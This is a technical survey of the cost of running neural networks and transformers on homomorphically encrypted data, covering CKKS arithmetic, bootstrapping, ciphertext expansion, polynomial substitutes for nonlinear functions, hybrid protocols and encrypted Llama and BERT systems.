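# The computational cost of running neural networks on homomorphically encrypted data

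## How a server computes on data it cannot read, and what each step costs

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add or multiply two ciphertexts, the scrambled form of the data, without the secret key. Whoever holds the key can decrypt the result and get the number that the same arithmetic would have given on the original data. Ordinary encryption protects data only in storage and in transit, as Moon, Yoo and colleagues point out in *THOR* (2025), and a server has to decrypt the data before computing on them.

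Neural networks consist largely of additions and multiplications, which makes them an obvious candidate for homomorphic encryption. A doctor might want a language model to summarise a patient's history without showing the history to the company that runs the model. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026), in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, list the alternatives to homomorphic encryption. The doctor could run the model locally if the company released the weights and the doctor's computer were powerful enough. The company could use a trusted execution environment, which is protected hardware that decrypts the data inside a processor, but the doctor would have to trust that hardware. Or the two sides could compute the result jointly by multi-party computation, which involves heavy traffic between them. Homomorphic encryption avoids these requirements, but it needs far more computation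 than plaintext inference (running the same model on unencrypted data).

### One request from start to finish

Kun (2026) gives timings for a complete small example in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*. HEIR is a Google compiler that turns an ordinary program into one that runs on encrypted data. The example is a network that detects card payment fraud from 82 numbers describing a transaction. It has three layers of 128, 64 and 2 units.

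Before the first request, the client generates its keys. The secret key, which decrypts, never leaves the client. The server receives evaluation keys, large public keys that let it multiply and rotate this client's ciphertexts but not read them. The client then encrypts the 82 numbers in 19 milliseconds and sends them to the server. The server evaluates the network in 2.0 seconds, of which the first layer takes about 1.2, and returns two encrypted scores. The client decrypts them in half a millisecond.

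The same network on unencrypted input takes 0.52 milliseconds, so the slowdown is about 4,000-fold. Both figures are for a single request, and the encrypted run used a single CPU thread. They exclude the network connection, creating and uploading the keys, and 0.57 seconds of preparation that the server does once per model. The example is also easy because the network is shallow enough to finish without bootstrapping, the most computationally demanding operation in homomorphic encryption.

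The model's weights normally stay unencrypted on the server. In *Cachemir*, a system that generates text by running a Llama model on encrypted data, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) describe the usual arrangement, in which the server holds the weights, the client holds a private input, and neither learns the other's secret. They assume that both sides follow the protocol correctly. The encryption hides the input from the server but does not prove that the server ran the model it promised to run.

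### Adding, multiplying and rotating

Most encrypted transformers use CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic on long vectors of real numbers, named after the four authors who published it in 2017. CKKS multiplies each number by a scaling factor, for instance 2⁴⁰, rounds, and encodes the whole vector as one polynomial m. The ciphertext is a pair of polynomials (c₀, c₁) such that

c₀ + c₁·s = m + e,

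where s is the secret key, e is a small random error, and all coefficients are integers modulo a very large number Q. The security rests on the error, usually called noise. Without it, anyone with a few known messages could solve for s.

Each number in the vector sits in its own slot, and every operation acts on all slots at once. To add two ciphertexts, the server adds their polynomials. To multiply them, it expands the product of the two expressions, which contains a term in s². The server then uses an evaluation key to convert that term into one that can be decrypted with s alone, a step called key switching. Multiplying by an unencrypted weight produces no s² term, so it needs no key switching and takes much less computation.

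Rotation shifts the numbers in a ciphertext from slot to slot. Neural networks require it because multiplication combines only numbers in the same slot. For example, in a dot product of two vectors of length four, one multiplication gives four products in four slots, which the server must then sum. It rotates the ciphertext by two places and adds it to the original, then rotates the result by one place and adds again. Each rotation requires key switching, and rotations by different distances use different keys.

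Yu and colleagues measured these operations on one Nvidia A100 GPU, using ciphertexts with 32,768 slots. A ciphertext's level is the number of successive multiplications it can still support. For bootstrapping, the level is the one the operation restores the ciphertext to.

| Operation | Level 1 | Level 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Add two ciphertexts | 0.010 ms | 0.035 ms |
| Multiply by unencrypted numbers | 0.066 ms | 0.179 ms |
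| Multiply two ciphertexts | 0.223 ms | 0.817 ms |
| Rotate | 0.164 ms | 0.608 ms |
| Bootstrap | 51.3 ms | 125.6 ms |

One bootstrap to level 13 takes as long as about 200 rotations at that level. Designers try to do most of the work at low levels because, as the table shows, every operation there takes a third or a quarter as long.

### Why the multiplications run out

Multiplying two numbers that each have a scaling factor of 2⁴⁰ gives a product with a scaling factor of 2⁸⁰. Without correction, repeated multiplication would soon make the scale larger than the modulus Q. CKKS therefore uses a Q that is the product of many primes, each roughly the size of the scaling factor. After each multiplication, the server divides the ciphertext by one of these primes, which brings the scale back to about 2⁴⁰ and leaves a smaller modulus. This step, called rescaling, uses up one level. When only one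 prime is left, the server cannot multiply again.

The limit applies to multiplicative depth, the longest chain of successive multiplications, rather than to the total number of multiplications. A thousand multiplications that don't depend on each other's results use only one level. Computing x⁸ takes three levels by repeated squaring, but seven by multiplying by x seven times.

A larger Q allows a longer chain, but it weakens the encryption unless the polynomials also get longer, which makes every operation slower. *Bootstrapping is All You Need* (Xiao, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual compromise as choosing a large depth, which makes bootstraps rare but ciphertexts larger and operations slower.

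Bootstrapping restores the lost modulus. The server takes an exhausted ciphertext, whose coefficients are integers modulo the last prime q₀, and reinterprets them as integers modulo the full Q. This takes almost no computation, but the ciphertext now decrypts to m + q₀·I, where I is an unknown polynomial with small integer coefficients. The server then removes q₀·I without decrypting. It moves the polynomial's coefficients into slots with one linear transformation, reduces each slot modulo q₀, and moves the results back with a second transformation.

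The reduction is the difficult step because additions and multiplications cannot exactly compute the remainder after division by q₀. *High Throughput Meets Low Latency* (Agulló-Domingo, Pascoe and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method. The function (q₀/2π)·sin(2πt/q₀) repeats every q₀ and nearly equals t when t is small, so it gives almost the right remainder, and a polynomial can approximate the sine. The refreshed ciphertext therefore holds only an approximation of the old message. Bootstrapping restores levels but does not undo the rounding errors that CKKS has already accumulated.

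### The size of a ciphertext

With Cachemir's parameters, encryption appears to make the data about 440 times larger. Each polynomial has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 coefficients, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 slots, and Yu and colleagues state a modulus of 1,763 bits. A ciphertext made of two such polynomials, with 1,763 bits per coefficient, would take 28.9 MB, while the 32,768 numbers inside need about 65 KB at 16 bits each.

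That figure is too high, because no ciphertext uses the whole modulus. Cachemir's first prime has about 53 bits and the other 28 have about 41 each, which adds up to 1,201 bits. The remaining 562 bits are presumably the margin for key switching, which temporarily extends a ciphertext to a larger modulus. The margin counts towards the security limit, but the server does not store it with the ciphertext. Bootstrapping uses 15 of the 28 levels (four for the first linear transformation, eight for the modular reduction and three for the second transformation), which leaves 13 for the network.

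A ciphertext in normal use therefore starts at level 13, with 53 + 13 × 41 = 586 bits per coefficient. It takes 9.6 MB if packed tightly (about a 150-fold expansion), or 14.7 MB (about 220-fold) if each prime's remainder occupies a 64-bit machine word, as is common in software. The expansion falls as the server uses up levels, to about 13-fold for a tightly packed ciphertext at level 0.

These ratios apply only when every slot holds a useful number. An input like the fraud detector's 82 numbers would leave nearly all the slots empty without making the ciphertext any smaller. CKKS slots can also hold complex numbers, and some systems halve the expansion by storing one real number in the real part of each slot and another in the imaginary part.

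Evaluation keys are even larger. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a framework that spreads encrypted inference over several GPUs, uses polynomials of the same length and a total modulus of up to 1,747 bits. With these settings, one key consists of four pairs of polynomials at the full modulus, or about 114 MB. A network that rotates by dozens of different distances needs gigabytes of keys for each client.

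### How long one bootstrap takes

You et al. measured one bootstrap at 18.8 milliseconds on a single H100, 19.0 on an RTX 5090, 31.8 on an A100 and 33.5 on an RTX 4090. Software and parameters matter as much as the chip. Cachemir takes 125.6 milliseconds, about four times as long, on an A100 with polynomials of the same length. Using eight H100s reduces the time to 11.5 milliseconds, a speed-up of only 1.6 times. Data exchange between the GPUs accounts for much of the shortfall from an eightfold speed-up.

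Some reported bootstrapping times are lower, but the results differ in precision and in how many levels remain. Agulló-Domingo and colleagues bootstrapped 16,384 slots in 4.82 milliseconds on one RTX PRO 6000, keeping about seven bits of precision and one level. They cite 14.5 milliseconds on one B200 for Cerium, another multi-GPU framework, which keeps about 20 bits and 18 levels. A chain of 18 multiplications would need one of Cerium's bootstraps or 18 of the shorter ones, which would take about 87 milliseconds. The shorter bootstrap suits low-precision work that needs a refresh at nearly every step anyway.

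Each bootstrap takes milliseconds, but a deep network needs a great many of them. When Moon and colleagues ran BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters, on 128 encrypted tokens with one A100 GPU, bootstrapping took 338 seconds, about 54% of the total runtime. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (2026), an encrypted implementation of Llama models, avoids nearly all bootstraps in the attention phase to save this time.

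### CKKS and TFHE

TFHE, the main alternative, works on small integers and in its basic form encrypts one value per ciphertext. Its bootstrap can apply any lookup table to that value while refreshing it, so a step function takes no longer to compute than a linear one. On an H100, the bootstrap takes 0.8 milliseconds for a single bit and 9.9 for a six-bit integer, according to figures that Agulló-Domingo and colleagues cite from the makers of the TFHE-rs library. CKKS is slower to refresh one value but much faster to refresh many. On an RTX 4090, Agulló-Domingo and colleagues measured 15.7 milliseconds for a TFHE lookup on one six-bit integer and 31.4 milliseconds for a CKKS lookup on 32,768 of them. The ratio of these figures overstates the advantage of CKKS, since a GPU can also run many TFHE bootstraps in parallel. CKKS still processes 78 times as many values per second as the best batched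 TFHE result on the same GPU, which was for single bits.

CKKS cannot directly evaluate arbitrary functions. It can only add, multiply and rotate, and any combination of additions and multiplications is a polynomial. Even its version of the lookup table is a polynomial, whose degree grows with the size of the table. A network's activation functions, divisions and comparisons therefore all need polynomial substitutes, and more accurate substitutes use more levels. A polynomial of degree 59 takes six levels, nearly half of what Cachemir has between bootstraps.

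### Four ways to state the cost

Published timings measure different things. Single-request latency is the time one client waits for a complete answer. Amortised time is the time for a batch divided by the number of inputs in it. A language model first reads the prompt (prefill) and then produces the answer token by token (decoding), so NVIDIA separates the time to first token from the time per output token, which is the delay for each token after the first. Cost per token is the price of the hardware for the whole run divided by the number of tokens produced.

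Suppose two systems run on the same GPU, which rents for $3.60 an hour, or a tenth of a cent per second. System A handles one request at a time, while System B packs 100 requests into the same ciphertexts. Every answer is ten tokens long.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 60 s | 600 s |
| Time per output token | 10 s | 100 s |
| Single-request latency | 150 s | 1,500 s |
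| Amortised time per answer | 150 s | 15 s |
| Cost per token | 1.5 cents | 0.15 cents |

B is ten times cheaper and ten times slower. Its designers could truthfully report an amortised time of one second per token, even though each client waits 100 seconds for the next word. If only one request arrives, B still runs for 1,500 seconds, and the cost rises to 15 cents per token. Batches are also harder to fill than in ordinary inference because, as Lim and colleagues note, packing requests together requires either several users who share a key or one user with many queries at once.

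A slowdown factor also depends on the hardware that runs each version of the model. Kun reports that a recommender model adapted for encryption takes five minutes on one CPU thread and, according to colleagues, about 500 milliseconds on a GPU similar to an H100. The unencrypted model takes 10 milliseconds on a CPU. The encrypted model on the GPU is therefore about 50 times slower, but the ratio would probably be larger if both versions ran on the GPU.

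## Replacing the functions that encryption cannot compute

Neural networks alternate between matrix multiplications, which suit CKKS well, and functions that are not polynomials, which CKKS cannot compute exactly. The main ones are:

| Function | Formula | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | Comparison |
| Max pooling | the largest of several values | Comparison |
| GELU | x·Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution | Exponentials |
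| Softmax | exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ) | Exponentials and division |
| Layer normalisation | (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) | Square root and division |

ReLU is the simplest example of a function that no polynomial can match exactly. It equals zero for every negative input, but a polynomial that equals zero along a whole interval equals zero everywhere. An ordinary program would check whether x is negative, but a server that could check the sign of an encrypted number would learn something about the client's data. Exponentials and division are also hard to replace with polynomials, because eˣ eventually outgrows any polynomial and 1/x goes to infinity near zero, which no polynomial does.

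The server can easily avoid computing the final softmax that many classifiers use to turn scores into probabilities. In *nGraph-HE*, Boemer, Cammarota and colleagues (2018) suggest leaving it to the client, who decrypts the scores anyway. But a transformer also has a softmax in every attention layer, and the server needs its output to continue.

### Changing the network

Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues (2016), in *CryptoNets*, replaced the activation function with x², which takes one multiplication. Their network recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, which are images of 28 × 28 pixels. It has five steps:

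1. a convolution with 5 × 5 windows, which produces 845 numbers
2. squaring
3. a fully connected layer with 100 outputs
4. squaring
5. a fully connected layer with ten outputs, one for each digit

Each step adds one to the multiplicative depth, and a total depth of five is low enough to avoid bootstrapping. The network classifies 99% of the digits correctly.

CryptoNets makes about 59,000 predictions an hour on a single PC, an average of one every 61 milliseconds, but it processes images in large batches. Each ciphertext holds the same pixel from 4,096 images, and the server takes 250 seconds to process the batch (4,096 ÷ 250 × 3,600 ≈ 59,000). A single image also takes 250 seconds, or 297.5 including encryption and decryption. Brutzkus, Elisha and Gilad-Bachrach (*Low Latency Privacy Preserving Inference*, 2019) later reduced the wait to 2.2 seconds by packing many values from one image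 into the same ciphertext, but throughput fell from 16.4 images per second to about 0.5.

Squaring works in CryptoNets because it happens only twice. After five squarings, an activation of 3 would grow to about 2 × 10¹⁵, while an activation of 0.3 would shrink to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. The weights between squarings can rescale typical values, but unusually large values still grow uncontrollably. ReLU doesn't have this problem because it never increases a value's magnitude.

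*nGraph-HE2* (Boemer, Costache and colleagues, 2019) notes that polynomial activations can cause numerical overflow during training. It also cites networks that lost accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. One network's accuracy fell from 84% to 81.5% when its designers replaced ReLU with a quadratic, and another's fell from 94.2% to 91.5% with polynomial activations.

### Approximating the functions

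A designer can instead keep the original function and fit a polynomial to it over the range of inputs that the network is likely to produce. For ReLU between −4 and 4, the best quadratic is

p(x) = x²/8 + x/2 + 1/4.

The polynomial's error never exceeds 0.25 within this range but grows quickly outside it. At x = 10 the polynomial gives 17.75 instead of 10, and at x = −40 it gives 180.25 instead of 0.

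Fitting the quadratic to a wider range makes it less accurate everywhere. The best quadratic between −40 and 40 is x²/80 + x/2 + 5/2, whose error reaches 2.5, including at x = 0. Reducing the error back to 0.25 over this range would take a polynomial of degree about 22, which uses five levels. A few extreme inputs can therefore mean that the function takes more computation for all the others.

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *THE-X*, adapted a transformer to homomorphic encryption by replacing all of its difficult functions. They used BERT-tiny, a language model with only two layers and a width of 128, and made three substitutions:

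- **GELU** became ReLU, which has a similar shape.
- **Softmax** became xᵢ · T(Σⱼ ReLU((xⱼ/2 + 1)³)). The cubic stands in for the exponential, and T is a small neural network that estimates the reciprocal of the sum. Chen and colleagues trained it on random inputs between −3 and 3.
- **Layer normalisation** became x·γ + β, where γ and β are constants that the model learns by imitating the original layer. The mean and standard deviation of the actual input no longer play any part.

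The average score across seven language tasks fell by 1.48 points. Replacing layer normalisation accounted for 1.08 points of the loss, replacing GELU for 0.25, replacing softmax for 0.09 and the encryption itself for 0.06. Accuracy on sentiment classification fell only from 82.45% to 82.11%, but the correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity fell from 72.8 to 68.4.

THE-X has the client compute every ReLU, including the one inside the softmax substitute, instead of approximating it. The server sends the encrypted inputs to the client, who decrypts them, computes the function and returns the encrypted results. Chen and colleagues argue that the design is secure because only ciphertexts cross the network. That protects the client's text from the server and from eavesdroppers, but the client sees intermediate values of the company's model. *East* (2023), a later paper on private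 inference, criticises THE-X for this leak, its loss of accuracy and its need for retraining. The running time and network traffic of THE-X are unknown because Chen and colleagues report neither.

Extreme inputs were also a problem. Most attention outputs lay between −1 and 1, but a few reached 10,000 before normalisation. Penalising large weights during training controlled these outliers, but this would take much more computation for a large model.

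*Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, the 2026 implementation of Llama-2-7B in CKKS, reduces outliers without retraining, partly by putting a few extra tokens before the prompt. Language models tend to produce their largest values at a few positions, often the first token. With the extra tokens in front, these outliers probably occur there instead of in the user's text. Because the extra tokens are the same for every user, the server can process them without encryption and save the results in the key-value cache, which lets the model reuse its work on earlier tokens.

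The other technique is to rotate the model's internal vectors. This is a geometric rotation, unrelated to the slot rotations of CKKS. For example, a suitable rotation turns (100, 0, 0, 0) into (50, 50, 50, 50), which has the same length but a largest entry half as big. In Llama-2-7B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, spreading one outlier evenly would make it 64 times smaller. The designers can cancel the rotation by applying its inverse to the next weight matrix in advance, so the model computes the same function. With a narrower range of inputs, polynomials of lower degree are accurate enough, and bootstrapping needs less precision.

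### Sending the step to the client

nGraph-HE, the 2018 system from Intel, was a compiler that let developers run a TensorFlow model on encrypted data by adding as little as one line of code. It supported only polynomial activations. Its successor, nGraph-HE2, also runs ordinary networks by means of client-aided inference, the method that THE-X later used for ReLU. The server computes the linear layers on ciphertexts and sends the results to the client, who decrypts them, applies ReLU or max pooling, and encrypts the answers again.

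Fresh encryption also restores all the levels, so the server never has to bootstrap. The ciphertexts can be much smaller too, because they only need enough levels to reach the next activation function. For the image classifier MobileNetV2, Boemer and colleagues used polynomials with 4,096 coefficients and a modulus made of three primes. Cachemir, the encrypted Llama system described earlier, uses 65,536 coefficients and 29 primes.

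Their version of MobileNetV2 sorts photographs of 224 × 224 pixels into 1,000 categories with 60.4% accuracy, the same as without encryption. On machines with 112 CPU cores, connected by a fast local network, a batch of 4,096 images took 1,559 seconds, an amortised time of 381 milliseconds per image. But each ciphertext combines values from all the images in the batch, as in CryptoNets, so a single image would still take about 26 minutes.

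The traffic was 207 MB per image, or about 850 GB for the batch. A single image would also require roughly 850 GB, because empty slots do not make a ciphertext smaller. When the client and server ran on the same machine, the batch took 529 seconds, so communication accounted for about two thirds of the time over the network.

Boemer and colleagues acknowledge that this method can leak information about the model and describe it as a placeholder for something more secure. The leak could be serious, because a client that computes the functions before and after a linear layer sees both the layer's inputs and its outputs. Each query then gives the client a set of linear equations in the weights. For a layer with 1,000 inputs, about 1,000 different queries would be enough to solve for all the weights.

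### Splitting each value between client and server

The server can prevent this leak by masking the values it sends. Suppose an encrypted activation is 7. The server picks a random number, say 50, and subtracts it from the ciphertext, so the client decrypts −43. The client's share (−43) and the server's share (50) add up to 7, but neither side knows the total. (Real systems use modular arithmetic, which makes the client's share look completely random.) The two sides then use multi-party computation to evaluate ReLU or softmax on the shares, and convert the result back into a ciphertext for the next linear layer.

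Combining homomorphic encryption with interactive protocols can be very fast for small networks. In a comparison by Boemer and colleagues, Gazelle (2018) classifies an MNIST digit in 0.03 seconds with 0.5 MB of traffic. *Iron* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies the approach to transformers, using homomorphic encryption for the matrix products and interactive protocols for softmax, GELU and layer normalisation. It preserves the accuracy of the original models and needs 3 to 14 times less traffic than earlier systems.

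BOLT (2024) reduced the number of slot rotations and used polynomials for some of the nonlinear functions. It can also discard half of the tokens to save work. *CipherPrune* (2025) criticises this step for removing the same proportion whatever the input or task, and notes that BOLT still struggles with long inputs. *A Survey on Private Transformer Inference* (2024) notes that the main advantage of such hybrids is that moving between the two methods resets the noise without bootstrapping.

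The disadvantage is network traffic. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) puts BOLT's traffic at about 64 GB for BERT-base. Transferring that much data over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about eight and a half minutes, not counting computation or delays between messages.

Later systems have reduced the traffic considerably. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Private Large Transformers Inference through Fine-grained Collaborative Computation*, report 72.2% less than BOLT and a running time 54% to 64% shorter. EncFormer halves the amount of data in each conversion by also filling the imaginary parts of the CKKS slots. Zhu and colleagues compared it with three earlier hybrids on models of the BERT and GPT-2 type:

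| Earlier system | Reduction in traffic with EncFormer | Reduction in latency with EncFormer |
|---|---|---|
| BOLT | 30.4 times | 9.8 times |
| BumbleBee | 2.6 times | 2.1 times |
| BLB | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |

EncFormer runs on GPUs, which may explain some of the reduction in latency. Zhu and colleagues also compared it with two systems that use only homomorphic encryption, this time with matching software. On BERT-base, EncFormer was 3.5 times as fast as THOR and 1.9 times as fast as Powerformer. But EncFormer requires the client to stay online and take part in every layer, whereas with THOR the client can send its ciphertexts and wait for the answer.

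### Looking up the result in a table

TFHE does not need polynomial approximations, because its bootstrap can also perform a table lookup. Concrete ML, an open-source library from the French company Zama, uses these lookups to run machine-learning models on encrypted data. It first quantises the model, rounding the weights and activations to small integers.

With four bits, for example, an activation can take 16 values, such as −4 to 3.5 in steps of 0.5, so a table for GELU has 16 entries. GELU(1) is 0.84, so the entry for 1 is the nearest available value, 1.0. The only error comes from rounding. Each extra bit of precision doubles the size of the table.

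In *Towards Encrypted Large Language Models with FHE*, Zama (2023) demonstrated the method on GPT-2. The server computed one attention head on encrypted data, and the client computed the rest of the model without encryption. Quantising the head to four bits preserved 96% of the original accuracy on about 80 sentences.

For an input of six tokens, this one head required 11,622 table lookups. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, so running them all on encrypted data would take about 1.7 million lookups, not counting the other layers. The number of encrypted multiplications in attention grows with the square of the input length. Zama put the running time at several minutes on a CPU and expected specialised chips to reduce it to under 100 milliseconds within a few years.

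Concrete ML's current mode for language models avoids these lookups. According to Zama's *Inference*, a page of the library's documentation, the client computes attention and the activation functions, while the server computes only the linear layers on encrypted data. Generating one GPT-2 token takes about 300 seconds without a GPU and about 11 seconds with one, though Zama does not specify which GPU.

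The two sides exchange about 2.2 MB per token for GPT-2 and 18 MB for a Llama model with one billion parameters. A 500-token answer from the Llama model would therefore require 9 GB of traffic. Network delay also slows each token. GPT-2 has four linear layers in each of its 12 blocks and one at the end, and each layer requires a round trip, for a total of 49 per token. If each round trip had a network delay of 50 milliseconds, this would add about 2.5 seconds per token.

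Zama lists protecting intellectual property as an advantage of this mode. But the client sees the inputs and outputs of every linear layer, as in nGraph-HE2, so a determined client could probably reconstruct the weights by solving linear equations. Quantisation makes these equations less exact, but more queries would compensate for that.

### A claim of 80 tokens per second

In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption on Llama 3 model for privacy preserving LLM inference*, Abdennebi, Kara and Lahlou (2026) report a much higher speed with the same library. They say their encrypted Llama 3 model generates up to 80 tokens per second on an Intel i9 processor, with a latency of 237 milliseconds and an accuracy of up to 98%.

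The latency is for a version that encrypts a single attention head in the first of 32 layers. Each layer has 32 heads, so only one head in 1,024 is encrypted, and the other 31 layers run entirely on unencrypted data. Even if the encryption worked perfectly, this latency would be of little use for estimating the speed of a fully encrypted Llama 3.

The timed runs also probably did not use encryption. Concrete ML has a "simulate" mode, which runs the quantised model on unencrypted data to predict its accuracy, and an "execute" mode, which computes on encrypted data. Abdennebi and colleagues measured almost the same time in both, for example 0.239 and 0.237 seconds. They also state that the encrypted head needs 5,208 lookups for a sequence of six tokens. Completing these in 0.237 seconds would mean averaging 46 microseconds per lookup on a desktop processor. An H100 takes 0.8 milliseconds for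 a lookup on a single bit. A processor with many cores can run several lookups at once, but that is unlikely to make up the difference.

The other headline figures also have problems. Abdennebi and colleagues calculate throughput by dividing the number of tokens per second by the running time, which makes the result about four times larger when a run takes 0.237 seconds. The 98% accuracy is for a setting called top-k at 500, which normally means the correct token only has to be among the model's 500 most likely choices. With top-k at 1, the same version's accuracy is 47%.

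## Running a whole transformer under encryption

In a fully encrypted design, the client encrypts the prompt and decrypts the answer, and the server does everything in between on ciphertexts. THOR, which took ten minutes to run BERT-base on an A100, works this way, and so do the Llama systems described below. Most of the arithmetic in these models is matrix multiplication. CKKS has no operation for reading a single slot, so the server must multiply matrices using operations on whole vectors, including rotations.

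### Multiplying a matrix by an encrypted vector

The usual solution is the diagonal method. Suppose the server has an encrypted vector x = (1, 2, 3, 4) and this unencrypted matrix of weights:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The server reads the matrix along its diagonals, wrapping round at the right-hand edge. It multiplies each diagonal by a rotated copy of x and adds up the products:

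| Diagonal | Rotated copy of x | Product |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 4) | (1, 2, 3, 8) |
| (2, 3, 1, 1) | (2, 3, 4, 1) | (4, 9, 4, 1) |
| (0, 2, 2, 1) | (3, 4, 1, 2) | (0, 8, 2, 2) |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 1, 2, 3) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |
| | Sum | (9, 19, 9, 11) |

The sum is the correct matrix-vector product. It takes four multiplications and three rotations, but only one level, because no multiplication depends on another.

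Multiplying a vector by a d × d matrix takes d multiplications and d − 1 rotations. Llama-3-8B uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, so one square weight matrix would need 4,095 rotations. Cachemir reports 0.608 milliseconds per rotation at level 13 on an A100. At that speed, the rotations would take about 2.5 seconds.

The server can avoid most of these rotations. In the example, the last two rows use x rotated by two and by three places. The server could shift those two diagonals back by two places in advance, which is easy because they are unencrypted. It would then multiply the first by x and the second by x rotated by one place, add the products, and rotate the sum by two places. That takes two rotations instead of three. With 4,096 diagonals in 64 groups of 64, this method, called baby-step giant-step, needs only 126 rotations, and the number of multiplications stays the same.

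A vector of 4,096 numbers also fills only an eighth of a ciphertext with 32,768 slots. Yu and colleagues use the empty space for extra copies of the vector. With eight slots and a vector of four numbers, their layout is (x₀, x₁, x₁, x₂, x₂, x₃, x₃, x₀). The first slot in each pair holds an entry of x, and the second holds the corresponding entry of x rotated by one place. One multiplication therefore covers two diagonals. Rotating the ciphertext by four slots prepares it for the other two, and a final rotation and addition combine the pairs. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the counts are:

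| Layout of the vector | Multiplications | Rotations | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded with zeros, as in an adapted version of BOLT | 4,096 | 375 | 1 |
| One copy | 8,254 | 252 | 2 |
| Eight copies, one after another | 1,046 | 103 | 3 |
| Eight copies, interleaved | 512 | 52 | 1 |

On a server CPU with 192 threads, the interleaved layout takes 4.3 seconds at level 13, compared with 68 seconds for the padded one.

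When the server processes many tokens at once, it can avoid rotations in these products altogether. *MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses each ciphertext to hold one feature (one position in the model's internal vectors) for every token, so each output feature is a weighted sum of ciphertexts. But a 128-token text fills only 128 slots, so the method needs 256 texts to fill a ciphertext. On one H200, MOAI runs BERT-base in 141 seconds per text, amortised over 256 texts. The whole batch takes about ten hours, and a single text would take about as long.

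### Preparing the weights

Before multiplying by a diagonal, the server has to encode it as a polynomial. Encoding can take longer than the multiplication, as Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found while building Themis, an open-source system that runs Llama-3-8B on encrypted data. When they first adapted THOR's method to the model, each layer needed 425,984 encoded pieces of weights. Arranging and encoding these pieces took 28.0 of the 44.1 seconds spent on each layer's matrix products.

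The server could encode the weights once and store them, but they would take up far too much memory. In *Cerium*, a framework for encrypted inference on several GPUs, Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2026) put the encoded weights of Llama-3-8B at 112 TB, compared with about 16 GB for the original weights at 16 bits each. Much of the expansion comes from packing methods that repeat the same weights within a vector. If the pattern repeats at intervals of a power of two, its encoded form also contains repeated values, and Cerium stores each of them only once. This reduces the encoded weights to 982 GB without losing precision.

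Themis reuses each encoded diagonal for several ciphertexts. It processes 128 tokens on one H100 in 366 seconds, compared with 1,652 seconds for the adaptation of THOR.

### Multiplying two ciphertexts in attention

In attention, the model takes the dot product of each token's query vector with the key vectors of other tokens. Softmax turns the resulting scores into weights, which the model uses to average the tokens' value vectors. Queries, keys and values all depend on the prompt, so both factors in these multiplications are encrypted.

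Multiplying two ciphertexts takes about four times as long as multiplying a ciphertext by plaintext weights. The server also cannot rearrange encrypted keys and values in advance, so it needs more rotations. In the THOR-style version of Llama-3-8B, rotations took 3.9 of the 4.9 seconds spent on the query-key product, but only 0.7 of the 36.8 seconds spent on all the weight products.

MOAI avoids some of this rearrangement. To compare every token with the one j places later, the server rotates the encrypted keys by j places, multiplies them by the queries feature by feature, and adds the products. The scores for each j form one diagonal of the attention matrix. Adding the diagonals gives the row sums needed for softmax without further rotations.

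The number of attention scores grows with the square of the prompt's length. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* limits the encrypted computation by encrypting only the last 128 of up to 4,096 input tokens. The server processes the earlier tokens unencrypted, so their keys and values act like plaintext weights. This would suit a prompt that puts a short confidential question after a long public document, but not one where the document itself is confidential.

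### Generating text with an encrypted cache

With a key-value cache, the server doesn't have to recompute the keys and values of all previous tokens for each new token. Earlier packing methods such as THOR's assume a fixed number of tokens, which makes the cache hard to extend.

Cachemir can add new tokens to its cache of keys and values. For Llama-3-8B, one ciphertext has room for the keys of eight tokens. The first eight slots hold the first entry of each key, the next eight hold the second entry, and so on. The server computes each new key with its entries eight slots apart, lined up with the free positions, and adds it to the ciphertext. After eight tokens, it starts a new ciphertext. Each token's value is instead spread over many ciphertexts, so that the attention output is already in the form the next layer needs.

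The cache takes about 17 GB for 1,024 tokens. Each client needs a separate one, because ciphertexts under different keys cannot share a cache.

Yu and colleagues estimate that a THOR-style system without a cache would need 32,088 seconds per layer on a CPU to generate one token in a 512-token sequence. The cache reduces this to 823 seconds, better packing to 523, and better placement of bootstraps to 478. On an A100 GPU, each layer takes 3.02 seconds, or 97 seconds per token for all 32 layers.

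The wait for the first token would be much longer. The 3.02 seconds include only 0.38 seconds for reading the 64-token prompt, because Yu and colleagues spread the reading time over the generated tokens. If they divided it among the 448 tokens that follow the prompt, reading the prompt takes about an hour and a half (0.38 × 448 × 32 ≈ 5,400 seconds).

The 97 seconds also leave out the final step, in which the model scores every token in its vocabulary and picks one. The server could send the encrypted scores to the client, who would decrypt them, choose a token and send it back encrypted. The round trip is short compared with 97 seconds, but the client has to stay online. If the server chooses the token, it has to compare about 128,000 encrypted scores, one for each token in Llama-3's vocabulary, and comparisons are hard for CKKS. Methods for doing this under encryption exist, but *Scaling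 up Privacy-Preserving ML* does not include one in its timings either.

### Where the time goes

Many people assume that softmax, normalisation and activation functions are the main cost of encrypted inference. Measured directly, they take little time:

| Share of running time | BERT-base, 128 tokens (MOAI, H200) | Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens (THOR-style, H100) | Llama-3-8B, one new token (Cachemir, A100) |
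|---|---|---|---|
| Products with weights | 18% | 64% | 26% |
| Products in attention | 6% | 11% | 5% |
| Nonlinear functions | 2% | 9% | 2% |
| Bootstrapping and other operations | 74% | 15% | 67% |

The last column leaves out the time for processing the prompt. In the middle column, the SiLU activation function takes only 0.4 of the 59.2 seconds per layer.

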